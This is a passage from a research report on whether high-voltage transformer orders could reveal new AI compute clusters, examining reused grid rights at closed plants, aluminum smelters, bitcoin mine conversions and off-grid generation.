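Constellation also had to find new grid rights for Crane. Nuclear News' *Constellation seeks FERC help with Crane restart* (2026) describes a PJM analysis suggesting the plant might not be connected until 2031, four years after its planned restart. In June 2026 federal regulators let Constellation move 760 MW of capacity interconnection rights to Crane from another of its plants, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). These rights let a generator count toward the region's required supply, and in PJM they normally expire a year after a plant closes unless the owner has applied to reuse them.

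The rights came from Eddystone, an oil and gas plant near Philadelphia. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Eddystone no longer needs them because the federal government gave Constellation special permission to keep the plant open past its planned closure. Eddystone has kept its equipment despite giving up rights, whereas Crane had a site on the grid but needed both transformers and rights. A list of plants with usable equipment would therefore be a poor guide to which plants have rights, and vice versa.

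Most estimates of capacity at closed plants measure how much power the sites could send to the grid. *How the AI data center boom is breathing new life* (Blum, 2025) cites an estimate by the energy research firm Enverus that at least 70 GW of retired American coal capacity could be converted to other power sources. At 700 MW per site, that would be about 100 sites. The estimate does not show whether any of them still has a working transformer or permission to draw large amounts of power.

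There is no comparable total for the rights to draw power. If every 1,000 MW of retired capacity came with the right to draw 30 MW for startup, 70 GW of retired capacity would come with the right to draw about 2 GW. This is only an illustration, since the terms vary and some rights will have lapsed, but it suggests that existing rights to draw power from the grid are a small fraction of the rights to send power to it.

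A developer can apply to draw more power from the grid, and strong transmission lines should help. But the grid operator has to consider whether the area can bring in enough power overall, as well as whether those lines can carry the same power in the other direction. When a 700 MW plant closes, the area has to get that power from elsewhere. If a 700 MW data center then opens on the site, the area needs 1,400 MW more from outside than when the plant was running at full output.

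Many of the grid connections will also go to new generators. WHYY reports that the energy company Vistra is installing solar panels and batteries at its coal plants in Illinois, and that offshore wind developers have used lines from closed plants in New Jersey and Massachusetts. Some utilities convert a coal plant to burn gas, as Xcel Energy did at Harrington in Texas. If the generator stays, it still needs its transformer, so a data center can't use that transformer.

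According to Benedict and colleagues, about 120 US coal plants are scheduled to shut down over five years. Some will close later than planned because power demand is rising and the federal government has ordered several to stay open. Blum reports, for example, that Maryland's Brandon Shores plant will run until 2029 instead of closing in 2025. While such a plant keeps running, it needs its step-up transformers for its own output.

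## Closed factories, smelters and cryptocurrency mines

Closed factories avoid the main technical problem with closed power stations. Their transformers were built to lower the grid's voltage, so a data center could use them as designed. Any interconnection rights that survive at the site are rights to draw power, because the previous owner was a grid customer.

Most factories use too little power for their sites to supply a large AI cluster. An appliance assembly plant may need only a few megawatts, enough for a few thousand H100s. The sites that could supply a large cluster mostly belonged to industries that use a lot of electricity around the clock, chiefly aluminum smelting and, more recently, bitcoin mining.

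### What a smelter's substation contains

Smelters make aluminum by passing direct current through molten salt in large cells called pots. Bell's *From smelters to servers* puts the electricity use of two recent American smelters at roughly 15 to 16 megawatt-hours per metric ton. At that rate, a smelter that makes 250,000 tons a year draws about 440 MW on average (250,000 × 15.5 / 8,760 hours).

Each pot needs 4 or 5 volts but a very large current, so smelters connect hundreds of pots in series to form a potline. Intalco, a closed smelter in Washington State, had 720 pots in three potlines and could make 279,000 tons a year. That works out to about 165 MW per potline. With 240 pots at 4.5 volts each, a potline would run at about 1,080 volts and 150,000 amperes.

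A smelter has both ordinary step-down transformers and rectifier transformers, which lower the voltage to around 1,000 volts and feed the rectifiers that convert alternating current to direct current. A data center has little use for the rectifier transformers because their output voltage is too low for its cables. Some new AI racks accept 800-volt direct current, but splitting a potline's current into thousands of protected circuits would require so much new equipment that a developer would have little reason to try.

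In some smelters, all the power passes through step-down transformers before reaching the rectifier transformers, so a data center could take over nearly the whole supply. In others, the rectifier transformers connect directly to the transmission voltage, and the only step-down units serve cranes, fans and the casting shop. Those units might carry 5% of the load, or about 22 MW at a 440 MW smelter. A monitor would need the substation's wiring diagram to tell which arrangement a smelter has.

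Smelters' grid connections usually have plenty of backup. If the pots lose power for more than a few hours, the metal in them can freeze, so owners pay for several lines and spare transformers. An AI developer would want similar backup.

Owners also have a strong reason to sell. S&P Global quotes Molly Beerman, chief financial officer of the aluminum company Alcoa, as looking for power at $30 to $40 per megawatt-hour, while data centers pay more than $100. For a site that draws 480 MW all year, a difference of $60 per megawatt-hour comes to about $250 million. Closing a smelter is also unlikely to lead to a transformer order for a replacement smelter in the United States, at least from Alcoa, which according to Bell does not intend to build new smelters there.

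### Closed smelters and their likely size

Bell lists most of the American sites that have come up for sale. The table converts their annual production capacity to megawatts at 15.5 megawatt-hours per ton, except for Hawesville, where the local utility has published the size of the connection. The smelters' owners reported the capacities used for New Madrid, Wenatchee, Rockdale and Eastalco.

| Smelter | Production stopped | Approximate demand | What has happened to the site |
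|---|---|---|---|
| New Madrid, Missouri | 2024 | 465 MW | Idle, with equipment widely thought fit to restart |
| Hawesville, Kentucky | 2022 | 482 MW | Sold in 2026 for an AI data center |
| Intalco, Washington | 2020 | 495 MW | An energy company has the right to develop 1,600 acres |
| Wenatchee, Washington | 2015 | 325 MW | Alcoa is considering a sale |
| Massena East, New York | 2014 | 150 MW | Close to sale to a bitcoin miner in April 2026 |
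| Alcoa, Tennessee | 2010 | 515 MW | Alcoa is considering a sale |
| Rockdale, Texas | 2008 | 470 MW | Sold in 2021; bitcoin mine and AI data center nearby |
| Eastalco, Maryland | By 2010 | 345 MW | Sold in 2021 for a data center campus |

The total is about 3.2 GW, but much of the equipment is probably gone. Eastalco's owner cleaned up and graded the land before selling it. Another former smelter, at Badin in North Carolina, was demolished in 2012. The transformers are most likely to still be in place at New Madrid, Hawesville and Intalco, which together drew about 1.4 GW. The Tennessee estimate is the least certain, because Bell's capacity figure implies that each pot there made more than twice as much metal as one at Intalco.

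Alcoa hopes to raise $500 million to $1 billion from ten closed sites. Bloomberg Law's *Alcoa Is Close to a Deal to Sell Smelter Site* (2026) describes all ten as former smelters, but Bell's descriptions show that they include a magnesium plant in Washington, a residue disposal site in Texas and a chemical plant in Florida, none of which would have had a smelter's power supply. Alcoa's chief executive expected the first site to become a data center and thought two more sales could soon follow, Aluminum Market Update reported.

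Massena East is the best evidence that computers can run on a smelter's old transformers. The bitcoin miner Coinmint leased space there in 2018 and advertised 435 MW of transformer capacity. A new mine would normally install far less before it had customers, so much of that capacity was probably the smelter's own. However, the figure is Coinmint's publicity claim, and the mine's actual load was much smaller. In April 2026 Alcoa was close to selling the site to another bitcoin company, NYDIG, and expected to close the sale around mid-year.

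High power prices have stopped production at several European smelters. Based on their published capacities, Slovalco in Slovakia drew roughly 300 MW, Neuss in Germany 250 MW and Delfzijl in the Netherlands 200 MW. All three stopped making primary aluminum in 2022 or 2023. A stopped smelter can restart, as Alcoa's San Ciprián plant in Spain began to do in 2025, and it would then need its transformers again.

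The potential is larger in China, where the government caps total smelting capacity and companies generally have to retire old capacity before adding new. In 2019 China Hongqiao, one of the world's largest aluminum producers, planned to move about 2 million tons of annual capacity from Shandong to Yunnan. At 13.5 megawatt-hours per ton, typical of modern Chinese smelters, that capacity would draw about 3.1 GW, nearly as much as all the American sites in the table. The new smelters in Yunnan would need transformers, so a monitor with access to the records of Chinese transformer factories might see replacement orders. It is unclear how much of the Shandong equipment is still there. Many of the old smelters also ran on the company's own coal plants, so some sites may have only a modest connection to the public grid.

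Smelters are easy to list. A monitor could check every closed one in the United States and Europe in person, much as inspectors might check working smelters under the proposed treaty on superintelligence.

### Hawesville: an old connection and a new substation

Hawesville seems at first like a site where transformer orders would not reveal a new cluster. Century Aluminum closed the smelter there in 2022 and sold it on February 2, 2026, to TeraWulf, the company behind the Lake Mariner campus. TeraWulf advertised about 480 MW of available power and "an on-site energized substation." E&E News' *Heavy industry competes with AI for grid access* reports a similar description in the company's federal filings.

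Kentucky's attorney general asked what upgrades the data center would need, and Big Rivers, the regional electric cooperative, answered in a June filing with the regulator. According to its *Response to the Initial Data Requests of the Attorney General* (2026), TeraWulf intends to build a new substation, and Big Rivers will move the five 161 kV lines from the smelter's substation to the new one.

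| Equipment | Reused or new | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Five 161 kV lines | Reused, with new end connections and two fiber-optic cables | $3.6 million |
| Big Rivers' 161 kV switchyard | Reused, with nine new circuit breakers, 18 disconnect switches, 15 surge arresters, and new relays and meters | $7.7 million |
| Smelter's substation | Disconnected | None listed |
| TeraWulf's substation | New | Part of TeraWulf's own construction budget |

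Under Big Rivers' *Justified DataPower LLC/TeraWulf Inc. Retail Electric Service Agreement* (2026), the utility delivers up to 482 MW at 161 kV, and the customer provides everything beyond the delivery point. At a power factor of 0.95, the lowest the contract allows without a penalty or new equipment, TeraWulf needs about 507 MVA of step-down capacity. That would take six 100 MVA transformers, or seven with a spare.

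Big Rivers' answer doesn't list those transformers, so TeraWulf could move the smelter's old ones into the new substation. That seems unlikely for a project of this value, because the smelter dates from around 1970 and any original transformers would be more than 50 years old.

Big Rivers (2026) told the regulator that the data center would start drawing power in September 2027 and reach the full 482 MW by the end of that year. At the average wait of 128 weeks, a transformer due in September 2027 would have to be on order by March 2025, almost 11 months before TeraWulf owned the site. TeraWulf may have ordered transformers without a site in mind, or found a faster supplier. In either case, a monitor who searched order books for "Hawesville" could have missed them. Following up on every large order from a bitcoin miner would have been more likely to find them.

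The old transmission lines at Hawesville probably did save TeraWulf close to a year, judging by its other Kentucky project, although the two sites differ in other ways. That project, the Muskie campus, is in an industrial park without such a connection. In its second-quarter earnings call, TeraWulf (2026) said it expected the utility there to build a new 345 kV substation and begin service in the last quarter of 2028. That is about two and a half years after the company announced the project, compared with 19 months from purchase to first power at Hawesville.

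The Hawesville cluster's full 482 MW could power about 400,000 H100s. In July, Skibell (2026) reported in *Bitcoin miner bets on AI with $19B deal in Kentucky* that TeraWulf had leased the site to Anthropic for 20 years. The state regulator approved the electricity contract on August 21, according to WEKU (2026), a Kentucky public radio station. Construction had begun by then, as TeraWulf (2026) told the state in a separate energy plan.

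In June, TeraWulf planned to use 370 MW for computers, leaving 112 MW for cooling and losses. The lease a month later raised the computers' share of the same connection to 401 MW. That leaves 81 MW and implies a PUE, the ratio of total power to computing power, of about 1.2. A monitor who knew only the connection's size would have missed this 8% increase in computing power.

### Other industrial sites

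Developers are looking at many other closed plants in Kentucky. AlCircle's *Kentucky's former aluminium smelter and uranium plant find new role* mentions former coal mines and the former AK Steel mill. Mines are the weakest candidates because even a big underground coal mine rarely needs more than a few tens of megawatts for its cutting machines, fans and conveyors, and owners often remove the substation when the coal runs out.

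The largest is the former uranium enrichment plant at Paducah, which could draw about 3 GW at its peak during the Cold War. The Department of Energy describes the developers' plans to add 2 GW of gas-fired generation, up to 2.6 GW of batteries and upgrades to the transmission lines, rather than rely on the power infrastructure left at the site. The gas plant will connect to the grid, so it will need new step-up transformers.

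### xAI's factory in Memphis

Colossus is the most famous AI cluster in a former factory. xAI installed it in 2024 in an empty Electrolux appliance plant in Memphis, Tennessee. The building was ready to use, which helped xAI start its first 100,000 H100s about four months after work began. Those chips would need about 120 MW.

The existing substation next to the factory could supply very little of the power xAI needed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tracks the site's power supply using satellite images and statements from the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water. In July 2024 the utility had 8 MW available at that substation and planned a second. By May 2025 xAI was drawing 150 MW from the grid, 142 MW of it from the new substation. The utility was also building a third substation to deliver another 150 MW that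 fall.

| Supply | Power | When | New high-voltage transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing substation | 8 MW | From 2024 | No |
| Gas turbines | About 420 MW installed at the peak | Spring 2025 | Not necessarily |
| Batteries | 150 MW, for short periods | 2025 | Not necessarily |
| First new substation | 142 MW | By May 2025 | Almost certainly |
| Second new substation | 150 MW | Expected in fall 2025 | Almost certainly |

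The site reused the factory building but needed new substations for most of its grid power. The existing equipment, which belonged to the utility rather than the factory, could power about 6,700 H100s, or 7% of the first cluster. It would provide less than 3% of the site's grid power once the third substation was running. The new substations had to carry 292 MW, which takes about 307 MVA of transformers, not counting spares.

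Gas turbines made up the shortfall until the grid power arrived. They were small units that came on trailers and generated at medium voltage, so xAI could connect them to the computer halls without raising the voltage to 69 kV. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permits for 15 temporary turbines, but an aerial photograph in April 2025 showed 35. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group that publicized the photographs, put their combined capacity at about 420 MW. xAI began removing turbines after public complaints, and in July the county approved 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October 19, 2025, shows 12.

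The batteries were Megapacks, container-sized units made by Tesla, Musk's car company. They only store energy, so they could not replace the turbines. They are useful because a training cluster's power use can jump by tens of megawatts in a second as thousands of chips start and stop together, and turbines and power lines handle such swings poorly.

Monitoring transformer orders might not have revealed the Memphis cluster in time. The transformers for the new substations were probably new, so someone must have ordered them. But the first new substation went from a plan to full operation in about ten months, a third of the average wait for a transformer alone. Either a supplier delivered unusually fast, or the utility or xAI had access to transformers ordered for another purpose. Popular Information found that xAI appears to have used Chinese components, which would fit a fast delivery. Because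 the turbines let the cluster start before the substation was ready, even a monitor with complete access to order books might have learned of the transformers only after the computers were running.

### Turning a bitcoin mine into an AI data center

A bitcoin mine is the closest thing to an AI data center that a developer can buy. It already lowers transmission voltage to feed thousands of computers, and most large American mines date from after 2021, when China banned mining. Their transformers are therefore much newer than a smelter's. The conversion still replaces most of what lies beyond the substation:

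1. **High voltage.** The power line, circuit breakers and step-down transformers can stay, provided they are large enough.
2. **Buildings.** Many mines are sheds or shipping containers with open sides. Developers usually put AI servers in new buildings, although some existing halls can hold air-cooled chips.
3. **Distribution.** Mining machines often share a single feed from a distribution transformer. AI servers need more power in each rack, and usually a second feed, so the developer adds switchgear, cables and distribution transformers.
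4. **Cooling.** Fans that blow outside air through a mine are not enough for the densest AI chips, which need liquid. At Hawesville, each of the two buildings will hold about 1.39 million gallons of water and coolant in closed loops.
5. **Backup.** A mine simply shuts down in an outage. An AI data center normally adds batteries, and often generators.

AI developers may want less backup power than is often assumed. According to Big Rivers' *Response to Commission Staff's Second Request for Information* (2026), TeraWulf plans only 10 MW of temporary generators at Hawesville, for network rooms and building systems. In a long outage, nearly all of the 401 MW of computers would stop. The utility may also cut the site off before most other customers in a severe power shortage. If a customer like Anthropic accepts those terms, a mine's interruptible grid connection may suit an AI cluster better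 than it seems. The site would also lack the long rows of diesel generators that the Federation of American Scientists counts among the features of a data center visible from space.

An AI developer could still order a new transformer as a spare. A miner with two 100 MVA transformers may load both fully and accept losing half its income if one fails. An AI developer who wanted a spare would have to buy a third to keep the same load. A monitor could easily mistake the order for routine maintenance, because it would be for one transformer instead of three, in the name of a bitcoin company, and for a site that already had a substation.

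### Conversions announced so far

Several of the largest American cryptocurrency mining companies have moved into AI. Most of the figures below come from their 2025 announcements and describe planned or contracted capacity.

| Company and site | Existing power | AI capacity planned or contracted | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific, six sites | Several hundred MW | About 590 MW of computing equipment | CoreWeave |
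| Galaxy, Helios in Texas | 800 MW approved | 526 MW of computing equipment | CoreWeave |
| IREN, Childress in Texas | 750 MW | 200 MW of computing equipment | Microsoft |
| IREN, three sites in British Columbia | 160 MW | Up to the full site load | Various |
| Riot, Rockdale in Texas | 700 MW | 25 MW at first, with possible growth to 200 MW | AMD |

Sites can have far more capacity under contract than in operation. At Lake Mariner, TeraWulf (2025) had leases for more than 520 MW by the end of September 2025 but had energized only 22.5 MW for AI, and it had reached 102 MW by July 2026. The first three companies in the table have contracts for roughly 1,300 MW of computing equipment at sites in Texas and elsewhere in the United States, but that total is a poor guide to how much is running.

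IREN's plan for British Columbia comes closest to pure reuse. The company said it would replace mining machines with AI chips in the same halls, which would leave the sites' total load about the same, so it would have no obvious reason to order a high-voltage transformer. The three sites together have 160 MW, which could power about 130,000 H100s.

The Childress and Helios mines are harder to interpret because they were still growing when their owners turned to AI. A mining company that builds a 750 MW substation has to order large transformers, and the transformer manufacturer's records would show those orders from a few years earlier, before the company changed how it used the power. A monitor could list every order from a bitcoin company from 2021 onward, since each order points to a site where an AI cluster could appear without another one.

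Riot's site shows that a nearby old smelter is weak evidence of reused transformers. The mine is on former land of Alcoa's Rockdale works, and Bell credits the smelter's grid connection with supporting the AI project there. But a grid connection can remain after its transformers are gone, as at Hawesville. The mine's existing supply could also cover Riot's initial 25 MW for the chipmaker AMD.

### How many mines there are

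The best-known count of American cryptocurrency mines dates from early 2024, when the US Energy Information Administration identified 137 of them. It found capacity figures for 101, which totaled 10,275 MW, an average of about 100 MW. The agency began a compulsory survey of miners' electricity use but dropped it after the industry sued, so the count relies on public sources.

The total could now be too low or too high. It leaves out the capacity of 36 mines, and companies have since expanded sites such as Childress. But it measures the most each mine could draw, and some of the mines have closed or already become AI data centers. It also includes mines at power plants, such as Greenidge's, which a monitor should not count twice.

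Only part of that power would reach AI chips after a conversion. The computers get 83% of the connection's capacity at Hawesville and 66% at Helios. If the same range held across all 10,275 MW, the mines could support 6.8 to 8.5 GW of computing equipment. Sites that had to keep a transformer in reserve would support less unless their owners bought another one.

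## Generating on site at medium voltage

A cluster on an empty site can also avoid high-voltage transformers by making its own power at low or medium voltage, as xAI did with its temporary turbines in Memphis. Developers have since ordered gas engines, small turbines and fuel cells for much larger sites.

### A 100 MW site

A data center with no grid connection and a load of 100 MW, including cooling, could run about 83,000 H100s at 6 MW for every 5,000. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) allows more power per chip, 131 MW for 100,000 H100s, because it sizes the supply for peak demand plus a 5% margin. At that ratio, the site could run about 76,000.

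Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describe the generators that developers are buying. The table applies their unit sizes to the 100 MW site:

| Generator | Size of one unit | Usual output voltage | Units needed for 100 MW | Units with spares | Total capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed engine | 4.5 MW | 480 V to 13.8 kV | 23 | 26 | 117 MW |
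| Medium-speed engine | 11 MW | 13.8 kV | 10 | 13 | 143 MW |
| Industrial gas turbine | 16.5 MW | 13.8 kV | 7 | 9 | 149 MW |
| Aeroderivative turbine (an adapted jet engine) | 30 MW | 13.8 kV | 4 | 6 | 180 MW |
| Fuel cell | 0.325 MW | 480 V | 308 | About 340 | 110 MW |

Vendors recommend at least one more generator than the load requires, and often a second, so that a breakdown during maintenance doesn't cut the supply. Pandey and colleagues' example for a 200 MW site has 26 engines of 11 MW, so 13 should be enough for 100 MW. With one engine out for maintenance and another broken, the remaining 11 would carry the 100 MW at 83% of their rating.

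At 13.8 kV, 100 MW takes about 4,400 amperes, slightly more than the largest standard circuit carries, so the developer would divide the load among several sections of switchgear. If the 13 generators are rated at 13.75 MVA each, their combined full-load current is about 7,500 amperes. With a typical reactance of 15%, they would deliver 50,000 amperes into a short circuit, which is manageable because the strongest common switchgear can interrupt about 63,000.

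The site still needs distribution transformers. The engineering firm HDR describes data centers as groups of 480-volt load centers of about 3 MW each, so 100 MW would take at least 34 transformers, or 42 if each is rated at 2.5 MVA. The batteries that smooth out AI training's power swings need transformers too. Liberty Energy, which supplies on-site power, reports that its data center clients install about half as much battery power as gas capacity. For the 13-engine plant, that would be about 70 MW of batteries, connected through perhaps 20 small transformers.

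Fuel cells need another set of small transformers because carrying their power around the site at 480 volts would take far too much current. At an Amazon campus in Hilliard, Ohio, 22 transformers will raise the output of 73 MW of fuel cells to 34.5 kV. At the same ratio, a 100 MW plant would need about 30, plus the usual ones to lower the voltage at the computer halls.

None of these designs includes a high-voltage transformer. They would still require orders for 50 to 100 small transformers, much like those for any large data center or industrial park.

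### What changes at 1 GW

Delivering a gigawatt takes about 44,000 amperes at 13.8 kV, 17,600 at 34.5 kV and 1,800 at 345 kV. Newkirk and colleagues assume that a large gas-powered site would step up the generators' output from 13–19 kV to 34.5 kV for distribution. The transformers for this step are still medium-voltage equipment, but three problems could lead a developer to choose a higher voltage.

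Distance is the simplest limit on medium-voltage supply. A typical underground circuit at 34.5 kV carries about 30 MW, so 1 GW needs around 35 circuits. This is practical across a mile-wide campus, where the cables lose only about 0.3% of the power. If the plant is ten miles away, perhaps beside a gas pipeline, the developer would need 350 miles of circuits and lose about 3%. A single 345 kV line could carry the same power, but it would need high-voltage transformers at both ends.

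Fault current also grows with the plant. Ten copies of the 100 MW design have 130 engines with a combined rating of about 1,790 MVA. If all of them fed one 34.5 kV bus, through transformers that add 8% to the generators' 15%, the currents would be:

- at full load, 1,790,000 kVA / (1.732 × 34.5 kV) ≈ 30,000 amperes;
- in a short circuit, 30,000 / 0.23 ≈ 130,000 amperes.

Common switchgear at this voltage can interrupt about 40,000 amperes. The developer would have to split the plant into at least four blocks that normally run separately, or limit the current between them with reactors.

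The third problem is that separate blocks cannot easily share spare generators. Pandey and colleagues estimate that redundancy adds 10% to 17% to the capacity of one gigawatt-scale plant in Texas. At that rate, a 1 GW plant whose engines all backed each other up would need 100 to 107 engines instead of 130. At Pandey and colleagues' price of $1,700 to $2,000 per kilowatt, the about 25 extra engines would cost roughly $500 million, so a developer has good reason to link the blocks, for example with a high-voltage bus.

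A site that did this would produce a stronger order signal than an ordinary 1 GW grid customer. Excluding spares, it would need around 1,200 MVA of step-up transformers and 1,050 MVA of step-down transformers, while the grid customer would need only the step-down units.

Heavy-duty gas turbines like those at Homer City, at roughly 400 MW each, are too large for medium-voltage distribution. A 1 GW site can therefore avoid high-voltage transformers only if it uses many small generators, keeps them close to the computers and divides them into blocks.

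OpenAI's Frontier campus in Shackelford County, Texas, could fit that description. According to Cleanview's *Stargate Frontier*, it will have 1.4 GW of computing equipment in ten buildings, up to 620 engines in ten power blocks, and no planned grid connection. Each block averages about 258 MW, enough to supply one building as if it were a separate site. The voltage between the blocks is not established. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) says that on-site plants often use medium-voltage electrical equipment and sometimes high-voltage, depending on the plant's size and design.

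### Direct current and solid-state transformers

Solar panels, batteries and chips all use direct current, so some designs leave out alternating current. Newkirk and colleagues model one in which electronic converters raise the output of solar panels and batteries to ±10 kV to cross the campus, then lower it to ±400 V in the computer halls. They find that this design costs 18% less on average than the same solar supply with alternating current. It is also the cheapest of their options in 85% of US locations once they count the value of starting sooner, although the share falls to about 55% if developers can build gas plants in three years instead of four.

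Existing solar-powered clusters are still very small. Holbrook and colleagues describe one in Sparks, Nevada, that has run since June 2025 on 12 MW of solar panels and used car batteries, with the grid as backup.

Solid-state transformers are another way to supply direct current. They can convert medium-voltage alternating current into 800-volt direct current for AI racks, using fast electronic switches and small internal transformers. *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (2026) concludes that their long-term reliability must improve substantially before they can replace conventional units at scale.

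Both technologies replace distribution transformers. A grid-connected site that adopted either would still need transformers to step 230 or 345 kV down to medium voltage, so neither technology changes the order signal much.

### Three designs, and when the order appears

Many sites that start on their own power plan to join the grid later. Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi (2026), in *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers*, set out a schedule for doing so:

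1. **By about month 24**, turbines or engines and batteries supply the first buildings through a 13.2 or 34.5 kV bus.
2. **By about month 36**, the developer installs and tests a 300 MVA transformer that will lower 345 kV to 13.2 kV. The site still has no grid power.
3. **Between months 48 and 60**, the grid connection opens. Some of the generators stay as backup.

The computers start about a year before the transformer is in place, but the developer may order the transformer much earlier. Ghosh and colleagues put the wait for a main transformer at 36 to 52 months. To have one by month 36, the developer would have to order it at the start of the project or up to 16 months earlier. A monitor with access to the order book would then have 24 to 40 months' warning before the computers started.

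A less organized developer could give no warning before the cluster starts running. At Wood Mackenzie's shorter average lead time of 128 weeks, a transformer not needed until month 60 could be ordered in month 30, six months after the cluster started.

| Design | High-voltage transformers | When the order appears |
|---|---|---|
| Islanded (no grid connection) | None if all power stays at medium voltage; otherwise step-up and step-down units | Never, or before the computers start |
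| Islanded first, grid-connected later | Step-down units for the grid supply | From about 40 months before the computers start to 6 months after |
| Grid-connected, with on-site backup | A full set of step-down units | Usually two years or more before the computers start |

In the grid-connected design, the backup generators do not change the transformer order. HDR describes diesel generators that run at 480 volts, the same voltage as the load centers, so their power reaches the computers without passing through the high- or medium-voltage equipment. The utility may also need its own transformers. FirstEnergy's *Sandusky South Substation and 138 kV Transmission Line Connections Project* proposes a 345/138 kV substation for a new data center in Ohio. The data center will take power at 138 kV, and as at Susquehanna, that power must then pass through a second set of high-voltage transformers.

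Some sites fall between these designs, and their transformer orders could mislead a monitor about the cluster's size. Holbrook and colleagues give the example of a 1,000 MW data center with 1,200 MW of its own generation and permission to draw only 250 MW from the grid. If its own power stays at medium voltage, it needs about 263 MVA of step-down transformers. From that order alone, a monitor would estimate the cluster at a quarter of its real size.

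### Sites from 2025 and 2026

| Site and user | On-site generation | Main equipment | Grid connection | High-voltage transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socrates North and South, Ohio (Meta) | 400 MW | At South, 15 small turbines and 15 engines | None at North | Not established |
| Socrates the Younger, Ohio (Meta) | 250 MW | Gas generators and 116 MW of batteries | None | Not established |
| Hilliard, Ohio (Amazon) | 73 MW | About 228 fuel-cell units | Yes | For the grid supply only |
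| Abilene, Texas (OpenAI) | 360 MW | Ten small turbines | Yes | For the grid supply |
| Frontier, Texas (OpenAI) | 2,580 MW | Up to 620 engines | None planned | Not established |
| Armstrong County, Texas (Google) | 930 MW | Aeroderivative turbines | None | Not established |
| Kilby, Texas (Microsoft) | 2,670 MW | Large gas turbines and batteries | Planned for later | Bought |

The Socrates plants come closest to the 100 MW design. Socrates South combines turbines of 14 to 23 MW with engines of 3 MW, totaling 306 MW to supply 200 MW. Pandey and colleagues think the mixture shows that the developer, the pipeline company Williams, put speed ahead of easy maintenance. Williams' *Socrates North and South Power Solution* (2025) says that both plants include substations. At this size, though, the substations could be entirely medium-voltage. The third plant won state approval in June 2026, according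 to Knox Pages' *OPSB authorizes construction of Licking County power plant* (2026). Together, the three plants could power about 540,000 H100s.

On-site power can enlarge a campus that already has transformers, as at Amazon's campus in Hilliard, Ohio. The Ohio Power Siting Board's *Staff Report of Investigation* (2025) puts the campus's grid load at 328 MW, which the utility built a new substation and 345 kV lines to serve. Amazon asked for more power, and the utility agreed to install fuel cells beside the newest building. They will connect at 34.5 kV to switchgear in the campus's existing transformer yard. The added capacity could power about 60,000 H100s, and a monitor who estimated the campus's capacity from its high-voltage transformers would miss it.

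Kilby will be off the grid at first, but it has already secured high-voltage equipment for its later grid connection. Argus Media's *Early gas turbine bet key to Chevron-Microsoft deal* (2026) reports that the investment firm Engine No. 1 secured about 4 GW of gas turbines, along with high-voltage transformers and breakers, before it became Chevron's partner in the project. A monitor would have seen the orders early, but under the name of an investment firm that did not yet have a data center customer.

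Evidence about the largest sites is therefore mixed. Public evidence shows that developers are building off-grid plants of 200 MW and more from small generators, and that at least one plant of over 2 GW uses high-voltage transformers. It does not yet show a gigawatt-scale cluster running without such transformers.

### How common on-site power may become

Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (June 2026) forecast in *US Grid Constraints* that behind-the-meter power will supply well over half of new US data centers from 2028. They expect yearly additions to grow from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030, while the grid gains only 15 to 20 GW a year of capacity that is dependable at peak times. They write for SemiAnalysis, which sells the energy model behind the forecast and benefits from interest in this market.

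The investment bank Goldman Sachs made a lower estimate, expecting on-site plants to meet between a quarter and a third of added data center demand through 2030, according to CoStar's *Batteries, on-site power plants may accelerate launch of new data centers* (2026). The different years covered by the two forecasts explain only part of the gap. If SemiAnalysis's yearly additions grow steadily and half of them use on-site power from 2028, the on-site share of additions for 2026 to 2030 would be at least 39%, even if none used it in 2026 or 2027. Goldman's report dates from November 2025, before many of the largest orders.

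A count of projects gives a share similar to Goldman's. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, had found 56 GW of planned behind-the-meter data centers by February 2026, about 30% of the US total, according to Energy Central's *Bypassing the Grid*. Some will never open, and Holbrook and colleagues expect only about 3 GW of computing equipment to be running on behind-the-meter power by the end of 2026.

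Some in the industry doubt that off-grid sites will become common. Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's head of data center energy, points out in Latitude Media's *Developers say off-grid data centers won't be a huge part* that an isolated site has to overbuild its power plant to match the grid's reliability, and that the extra generators sit idle most of the year. Google is nevertheless building the 930 MW off-grid plant in Armstrong County.

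These figures all overstate the gap in the order signal because they count every kind of behind-the-meter power. Kilby counts as behind-the-meter power, as does a Google project in Wyoming that will combine 900 MW of fuel cells with more than 1 GW of heavy-duty turbines. No published forecast separates out the share that will stay at medium voltage, which a monitor would want to know.

The transformer shortage is one reason for the growth. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe utilities that promise power for 2027 and then postpone it to 2029 because main transformers and high-voltage breakers are unavailable. Long waits make transformer orders a useful early warning, but they also push developers toward designs that don't require ordering transformers.

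### From transformer makers to generator makers

A cluster that makes its own power has to buy generators, so a monitor could look for those orders instead. The makers are a more varied group:

| Equipment | Main makers | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Large power transformers | A handful of plants in North America; imports supply most of the US market | 128 weeks on average in 2025 |
| Heavy-duty gas turbines | GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power | New orders arrive after 2030 |
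| Small gas turbines | The same three, plus Caterpillar, Everllence and others | 12–36 months in late 2025 |
| Gas engines | Wärtsilä, Bergen, Everllence, Jenbacher, Caterpillar, Cummins and others | 15–24 months in late 2025 |
| Fuel cells | Bloom Energy, with nearly all orders | About two years of output already on order |

Holbrook and colleagues counted 22 manufacturers that had each secured data center orders of several hundred megawatts for off-grid power by September 2026, up from 12 a year earlier. Firm orders for behind-the-meter AI power totaled 75 GW, of which developers placed about 20 GW in the second quarter of 2026. The researchers also found that buyers were moving from turbines, which had sold out, to engines.

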